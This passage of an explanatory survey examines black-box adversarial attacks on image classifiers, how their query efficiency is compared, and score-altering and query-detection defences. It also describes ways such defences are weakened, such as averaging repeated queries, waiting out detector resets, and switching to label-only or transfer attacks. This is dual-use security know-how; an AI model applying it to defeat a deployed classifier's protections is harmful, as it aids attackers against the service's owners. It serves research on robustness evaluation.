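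This explains only part of the change, because IMPACT's two averages are inconsistent. Raising the limit let IMPACT succeed on another 2.2% of images. For its average to rise from 676 to 1,044, those images would have needed about 13,500 queries each, which is more than the limit. The images that STROKE gained would have needed about 6,000 each, which is possible. *STROKE* gives six such pairs of untargeted results for each attack, covering three models and two areas. All of STROKE's pairs pass this check, but only one of IMPACT's does. The IMPACT figures for the two limits may come from separate runs with settings that depend on the limit, or they may follow a different counting rule.

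*STROKE* takes these IMPACT figures from the earlier paper and states that they aren't matched reruns. Copied figures can be far off. For Patch-RS, a version of Sparse-RS that optimizes a single patch, the copied average on a vision transformer was 1,524 queries, while a rerun gave 2,915.

For ResNet-50, *STROKE* also reran both rivals on the same images and hardware, with the same way of counting queries and three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices that an attack makes. The limit was 10,000:

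| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE's lead over IMPACT in average queries shrinks from 248 to 43, and it now comes entirely from STROKE failing less often. If each failure is counted as using the full query limit, IMPACT averaged about 437 queries when it succeeded and STROKE about 646. Like attack B, IMPACT uses fewer queries on the images it solves, but it solves fewer images.

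STROKE's lead of 43 queries is also fragile. The test used 500 images, so one more failure would add almost 20 queries to an attack's average. Three more failures would put STROKE behind, and an unlucky seed could easily cause them. *STROKE* combines its three seeds into one figure without giving the spread between them.

The difference in success rates is more reliable. If the percentages are treated as coming from a single run on 500 images, STROKE failed on 8 and IMPACT on 21. Both attacks were run on the same images, so a paired test can use only the images on which one succeeded and the other failed, and measure how evenly those successes are split. If IMPACT failed on all 8 of the images on which STROKE failed, the results differ on 13 images, and STROKE succeeded on all 13. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven about 0.02% of the time. If the failures don't overlap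 at all, the split is 21 to 8 in STROKE's favour, and one that uneven would happen by chance about 2.4% of the time. The evidence favours STROKE in both cases, but these probabilities differ about a hundredfold depending on how many failures overlap, which can't be determined from the percentages.

The 2% limit also complicates the comparison because STROKE doesn't apply it to individual images. STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average coverage of the whole batch reaches 2%, and that average includes images on which it has already succeeded and stopped. Suppose it has fooled the classifier on 90% of the images with an average coverage of 0.5%. The other 10% could average 15.5% coverage before the batch average reached 2%, unless a separate limit on the number of rectangles stopped the attack first. The hardest images may therefore get the largest perturbations. The comparison doesn't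 show how the attacks would rank if each image had the same strict limit.

Average query counts are of very little use for comparing targeted attacks, because when most attempts fail, an average that includes them mainly reflects the query limit. With 1% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries, IMPACT succeeded on 38.4% of images and STROKE on 31.8%, yet STROKE's average was slightly lower, at 8,183 queries to IMPACT's 8,239. Failed attempts, each counted as 10,000 queries, account for 6,820 of STROKE's 8,183.

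### Comparing by running time

In the rerun table, IMPACT took about 100 times as long per image as STROKE but made only 5% more queries. STROKE took about 0.3 milliseconds per query and IMPACT about 27. Both attacks queried the same classifier on the same hardware, so the classifier can't account for the difference. Nearly all of IMPACT's time must have gone to computing what to try next.

Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons should take local running time into account. Their argument is strongest for transfer attacks, which make no queries during local work. Researchers usually compare these attacks after the same number of steps, but an attacker has no reason to stop at step 40 if more steps would help and there is time to run them. A fixed number of steps therefore puts attacks with fast steps at a disadvantage. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success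 rate levels off, and comparing attacks at equal running time or equal use of another computing resource. They also cite a study of real attackers, who counted total effort and preferred methods that were low-effort and easy to automate.

One recommendation for attacks that query the target is to report running time alongside the query count. The example given is BayesOpt, the label-only attack from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to all the answers received so far and uses that model to choose the next query. This saves queries but takes time. The model needs a table with one entry for every pair of past queries, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increases the table from a million to 100 million entries.

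Suya and colleagues ran BayesOpt and RayS against InceptionV3, with limits of 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At low query counts, BayesOpt consistently had the higher success rate, but RayS was well ahead when they plotted success rate against running time. A tester who pays for each query might therefore choose BayesOpt, while someone who runs the model freely on their own machine would probably choose RayS. When the attacks could see all the scores, the Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures, so there was no such trade-off.

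One objection to comparing attacks by running time is that it depends on the hardware and the code. Suya and colleagues ran their attacks on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, while *STROKE* used an H200, a much faster data-centre card. New hardware can also change which of two attacks is faster. Suppose attack X spends 10 seconds on the graphics card and 1 second on the main processor, while attack Y spends 2 seconds and 6 seconds. Y is faster, taking 8 seconds in total to X's 11. With a graphics card ten times as fast, X is faster, taking 2 seconds to Y's 6.2.

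An attack's implementation matters at least as much. Suya and colleagues also tried another attack based on Bayesian optimization, but they left it out of their comparison because the published program was extremely slow and didn't succeed. A program may be slow because the method is slow or because the code was written carelessly, and we can't tell which from its running time.

They concede that measuring time has limitations, but say they chose it because the amount of computation in an attack's individual operations is hard to standardize across machines. They reduced one source of error by running only one experiment at a time. Forward-pass units don't depend on the machine, but they leave out the work that makes BayesOpt and IMPACT slow. It makes sense to report both, timing all the compared attacks on the same machine.

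Differences in running time also matter less when the target is slow to answer. If a larger classifier took 0.1 seconds per query and the attacks had to wait for each answer, STROKE would take about 80 seconds per image and IMPACT about 106. The difference between them would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 1.3.

### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to avoid comparing figures from different papers. Its code breaks every query-based attack into the same four parts: choosing a starting point, querying the model, generating a change and deciding whether to accept it. The code for two attacks therefore differs only in the parts that define them. The benchmark includes 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and reports 14,950 evaluations, 1,618 of them for query-based attacks.

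The main tests of query-based attacks limit the perturbation to 0.03 in the l-infinity norm or 3 in the l2 norm. They allow 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would fail on every image with only 10,000. The ImageNet test set has one image from each of the 1,000 classes.

Attacks that used surrogate models did best. CISA, which uses a surrogate to approximate the target's gradients, led the label-only attacks, and MCG led the score-based ones. Among attacks without surrogates, the Square Attack was the strongest random search that used scores, SignHunter was the strongest method that estimated gradients, and RayS was the best label-only random search. These rankings agree with most of the separate studies, but they don't show that CISA is a better search method than RayS, since only CISA had a surrogate.

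The attacks kept the same order when Zheng and colleagues compared them on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. Results for individual images varied widely, but averaging over 1,000 of them removes most of this variation. If the images are independent, the standard deviation of a measured success rate is at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Attacks whose success rates differ by less than that need a more careful comparison. Some images also resisted nearly every attack, apparently because they were far from the decision boundary. Paired tests are useful here because they remove the variation in difficulty that all the attacks share.

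The benchmark's mean and median query counts share the weakness described earlier: they cover only successful attempts. To compare how hard different classifiers are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean by the success rate, which penalizes failures too lightly. This ratio is 421 for attack A and 250 for attack B, so B still looks better, even though it used 2,700 total queries per success and A used 926. By the same ratio, the newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. Separate success rates and query counts would support that conclusion better.

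Attacks run through shared code may still not be treated equally. Zheng and colleagues used the original papers' settings where they existed and looked for reasonable ones where they didn't. They also ran most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one, so a poor result may mean that an attack was used outside the conditions it was designed for. The benchmark doesn't use running time as a metric. It covers attacks from 2017 to 2023 that limit the l2 or l-infinity size of the change, so it can't rank STROKE and IMPACT against each other, since they limit the area they cover.

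Suya and colleagues add that many comparisons use tests that are too easy, because most attacks do well in untargeted tests on ordinary models with large budgets. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst transfer attacks they tried differed by about 30 percentage points. They recommend that comparisons include targeted attacks, smaller budgets and adversarially trained models.

### A reporting checklist

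Each item below would have prevented or exposed a mistake in one of the comparisons so far.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Target model, including its exact weights | RayS needed a median of 328 queries on one ResNet-50 and 721 on another, although the second test had the looser budget. |
| Norm | RayS under l-infinity and HopSkipJump under l2 look comparable, but they had different tasks. |
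| Perturbation budget for each image | ZO-ADMM looked stronger than the Square Attack because it had no budget. STROKE's 2% is an average over a batch. |
| Feedback | BayesOpt led RayS at low query counts when both saw only labels, but it lost to the Square Attack when both saw scores. |
| Surrogate models | CISA and MCG can look like better search methods when part of their advantage comes from surrogates. |
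| Rule for counting queries | One "round" can be a single query in one attack and eight or 100 in another. |
| Query limit | With failures included, B has the lower average at a limit of 500 and A at 10,000. |
| Full curve of success against queries | A and B have the same median of 100, which hides a gap of 15 percentage points in their final success rates. |
| Failures and excluded inputs | B's average is 200 without failures and 2,160 with them. The 2005 spam results left out up to 27.6% of runs. |
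| Seeds, and the spread between them | Three more failures among 500 images would erase STROKE's lead of 43 queries. |
| Paired tests, with results for each image | The same two success rates can be strong or only moderate evidence, depending on which images defeated each attack. |
| Running time, hardware and software | STROKE and IMPACT made similar numbers of queries, but one took 100 times as long. |

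## Does a high query count show that a classifier is safe?

If the best published attack needs 5,000 queries per image and the classifier's owner stops anyone who makes 500 similar ones, the classifier may seem safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Known attacks need at least n queries.
2. No better attack needs far fewer.
3. The defender can limit or notice the queries before the attacker has made n of them.
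4. The attacker has no other source of information about the model.

If all four hold, attackers run out of queries too early, and the classifier is safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist.

### What a measured count establishes

The n in the first premise is usually a mean or a median, and many images need far fewer queries than that. The Square Attack's first random pattern fooled InceptionV3 on about 35% of images, so even a limit of one query wouldn't have protected those. A defender needs the full curve of attack success rate against number of queries, to find the success rate at a limit they can enforce.

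The second premise is harder to support because it covers attacks that nobody has written yet. If an attack succeeds with 5,000 queries, 50 might also be enough. A measured count is therefore an upper bound on the number of queries needed under one stated form of access, but showing that a classifier is safe requires a lower bound. The measured count can be far above the minimum. ZOO's 2017 method takes 301,056 queries to estimate one full gradient for an ImageNet photograph, while the 2019 Square Attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with an average of 73.

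Głuch and Urbanke proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs, but only for particular learning algorithms on artificial tasks. They also argue that limiting queries might protect a model even if, for some tasks, no classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. A high query count is therefore a reasonable goal, but measuring existing attacks can't prove that a defender has reached it.

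### Defences that alter the scores

Three defences from 2026 raise the query count by changing the scores the model returns. They keep the predicted label the same, so they don't reduce accuracy.

The first appeared in February. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, divide the range of possible margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length 6. Each interval consists of narrow bands that alternate between two rules. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, the reported margin is 1.8 + 0.7m in half of the bands and 1.8 − 0.3m in the others. Under the second rule, an image closer to the decision boundary appears to be further away. Here is how this could mislead an attack that keeps a change whenever the reported margin falls:

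| Image | True margin | Reported margin | The attack's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 | 4.53 | |
| Change 1 | 3.1 | 0.87 | Keep |
| Change 2 | 2.0 | 3.20 | Reject, although it is closer to the boundary |
| Change 3 | 5.0 | 0.30 | Keep, although it is further away |

The attack drifts away from the boundary and can recover only if a single change moves it all the way across. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even unlimited queries would rarely help. If each change can move the true margin by at most 0.5, the chance of success is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. The proof covers only attacks that start from a true margin of at least 6 and follow the reported margin in small steps, so it doesn't cover an attacker who ignores the scores.

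*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July, instead multiplies all the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10, chosen anew for each query. A multiplier of k raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power k. Suppose the model gives the handwritten 3 a probability of 0.60 for "3" and 0.30 for "7", with the rest split equally among the other eight digits. The true margin is 0.30, but the reported margin would be 0.10 with a multiplier of 0.5, 0.60 with a multiplier of 2 and 0.998 with a multiplier of 10. An attacker trying to shrink the margin can therefore mistake a useless change for progress when the multiplier is low, or miss real progress when it is high.

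The October defence, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, uses no randomness. For each query, it computes how the logits respond to small changes in the input. It then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the direction in which the reported margin falls fastest differs as much as possible from the direction in which the true margin falls fastest. This adds about 15% to the model's response time.

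The table gives success rates for some of the attacks tested. All are untargeted with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, except BruSLeAttack, which is sparse.

| Defence | Model | Query limit | Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | Square Attack | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Dashed Line Defense | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | Square Attack | 84.9% | 9.0% |
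| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | NES | 99.3% | 57.8% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% |
| Gradient confusion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Square Attack | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| Gradient confusion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Bandits | 98.0% | 28.1% |
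| Gradient confusion | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 38.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the models and query limits differ. Average query counts would be even more misleading. With the gradient confusion defence, the Square Attack's average for successful attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 112 queries to 11, because it succeeded only on images that needed very few. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the average rises from 118 to 696.

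This protection makes confidence scores less reliable for honest users. In the Dashed Line example, the true margin of 5.0 became 0.30, which with only two classes would lower the model's confidence from 99% to 57%. Random Logit Scaling raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.027 to 0.040 on a CIFAR-10 model. Gradient confusion is supposed to change the probabilities by a total of at most 0.5 per image, but the average change on ImageNet was 0.58, possibly because the defence rescales the probabilities after choosing them.

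### How well do these defences hold up?

Several earlier defences have proved less effective against attacks adapted to them. For example, Fu and colleagues tested a 2022 defence called AAA, which also alters the scores. On a WideResNet-50 protected by one version of AAA, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 26.6% of images, while an adapted attack succeeded on 77.8%.

Their own defence did better, with the strongest of their adapted attacks succeeding on 39.1% of images. But that attack succeeded on only 41.9% when the model had no defence, so the defence made almost no difference to it. This adapted attack is therefore weak, and a stronger one might exist.

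Random Logit Scaling is vulnerable to attackers who average the answers to repeated queries. Over 1,000 steps against a CIFAR-10 model, the Square Attack succeeded 40.5% of the time with one query per step and 55.5% with ten. Averaging takes up to ten times as many queries. The defence is meant to force this increase, but the extra queries delay attackers without changing what they can eventually find.

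Gradient confusion doesn't fully hide the true direction either. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the reported and true directions stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. A small step 27 degrees off still has 89% of the effect of an equally long step in the true direction. For tiny random steps, a 27-degree error would make an attack choose wrongly 27/180, or 15%, of the time. That error rate seems too low to explain the large drop in success rates, so much of the protection may come from how the defence affects larger steps.

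The adapted tests of gradient confusion were also weak. On a vision transformer, two adapted attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, while the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%. One averages the classifier's answers to repeated queries, which can't help when the same input always gets the same answer. The other was designed for AAA, a different defense.

### Gradient masking

Whether an input is adversarial depends on the label the model gives it, and these defences never change a label, so the same adversarial examples exist with and without them. The defences make those examples harder to find from the scores, but do not make the classifier more robust.

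A model can accidentally look more robust than it is because of gradient masking, which *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) defines as a failure to estimate the gradient correctly in a white-box attack. In its tests on voting data, some trained classifiers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, because computer arithmetic has limited precision. For the usual training loss, the derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one. When the model is right and the probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, every derivative is zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. A modified loss solved the problem.

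A model with no robustness can still take a very large number of queries to attack. Suppose a classifier reports a margin of 0.4 for every small change to an image, unless the changes to 20 particular pixels have a certain pattern of signs, in which case it misclassifies the image. An attacker can't tell from the scores whether they are getting closer. A random pattern works about once in a million tries, so an attacker who has to guess needs about a million queries on average, while one who can read the pattern from the weights needs none.

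One sign of gradient masking is a white-box attack that is weaker than a black-box one, since it should normally be at least as strong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats unreliable gradients as a likely explanation for this result. *Fluently Lying* (2026) names transfer attacks that outperform white-box attacks as the main warning sign. In its tests on an object detector, transfer attacks had almost no effect and white-box attacks had a strong one, which counts against masking.

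Another test is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and rebuilds each image before classifying it. The attack worked about as well with noise, which suggests that the original gradient was useless and that the defence's apparent robustness came from masking. Accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget is also suspicious, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found irregular results of this kind on one of its models.

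Adversarial training instead changes the labels that the model gives to altered images, which is why it also raised accuracy under a white-box attack in the tests by Eykholt and colleagues.

A defender could reply that outsiders don't have the weights, so a classifier that is hard to search is safe enough. That reply relies on the third and fourth premises.

### Detecting related queries

Query-based attacks submit many versions of the same image, and a defender can look for these versions. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that does this efficiently. The system rounds each pixel value to a coarse level, lays the values out in a row and slides a short window along them. It turns each window's contents into a code (a hash) that an outsider can't reverse, and keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match codes in an earlier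 query's fingerprint, the system flags the new query as part of an attack.

Small changes to an image leave most of its fingerprint intact. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those windows, or 0.7%, so on average it changes fewer than one of the fingerprint's 50 codes.

Blacklight detected every run of five attacks on four image collections before the attack succeeded. Detection usually took two to seven queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Blacklight compares queries from all users, so splitting an attack across several accounts doesn't hide it.

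Blacklight periodically clears its stored fingerprints, and Li and colleagues considered an attacker who waits for each reset. They estimated that with a daily reset, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years. This estimate depends on the number of queries that attack needed, so a more efficient attack would take less time.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what honest users submit. A security camera, for example, produces long runs of nearly identical images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a stream of queries in which two-sevenths of the harmless images were camera stills. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 31% of harmless queries as attacks on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. Tuning the settings removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed 33%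 of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 46% on ImageNet.

Their own system, from June 2026, adds a second check. After finding a group of at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the model's score for the original class is correlated from one query to the next. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its scores tend to drift. Scores for camera stills are supposed to vary without drifting.

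| System | Data | Attack queries detected | Harmless queries wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 31% |
| Blacklight, default settings | ImageNet | 91% | 42% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | ImageNet | 100% | 6% |

These rates are averages over five attacks, and the false-alarm rate on ImageNet reached 9% for one of them. Lee and colleagues define the rates in two incompatible ways. The column headings follow the first definition, because the second would require the two rates in each row to add up to 100%, which they don't.

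A false-alarm rate of 6% could overwhelm a large service. If a million queries arrive in a day and 1,000 belong to attacks, the system would flag all 1,000 along with about 60,000 harmless queries, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for a service that rarely receives similar images.

Detection must also happen before the attack succeeds. The new system needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The Square Attack's median on an undefended ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so it would often succeed before it was detected. Raising the number of queries an attack needs helps here even if it doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it gives the detector more time.

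Attacks adapted to detectors have weakened some earlier systems, including Blacklight. Lee and colleagues tried two such attacks on the first stage of their own system, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But they used only 20 images from each collection, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

### Labels and surrogates

The fourth premise fails if the attacker can use the labels. Fu and colleagues state that their defence does not affect label-only attacks, and *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges the same weakness. Gradient confusion also leaves every label unchanged, so a label-only attack would work exactly as it does against the undefended model.

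Label-only attacks have become much more efficient. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, RayS and ADBA each fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 99% of images. Under the same limits, the best score-based attack on a ResNet-50 protected by Random Logit Scaling succeeded on 59.6%. The two networks may have had different weights, but the gap is large. An attacker facing altered scores would probably do better with a label-only attack.

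Altered scores can't protect a model better than returning only the label, but they still give honest users some indication of the model's confidence. Random Logit Scaling with multipliers of up to 1,000 loses most of that benefit. More than 99% of its multipliers are above 10. In the example of the handwritten 3, a multiplier that large gives the top class a probability of at least 99.9%, so the scores reveal little more than the label.

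Older label-only attacks make long runs of similar queries, which a detector can catch. Lee and colleagues detected at least 98% of queries from two such attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Combining altered scores with detection is therefore more promising than using either alone.

Neither defence stops an input that an attacker crafts on a surrogate model and submits once. This transfer attack produces no run of similar queries to detect and doesn't need the target's scores. Li and colleagues recommend combining Blacklight with adversarial training for this reason. The attack may still fail if the attacker has no suitable surrogate, but that depends on which data and models outsiders can obtain, which a count of queries to the target doesn't measure.
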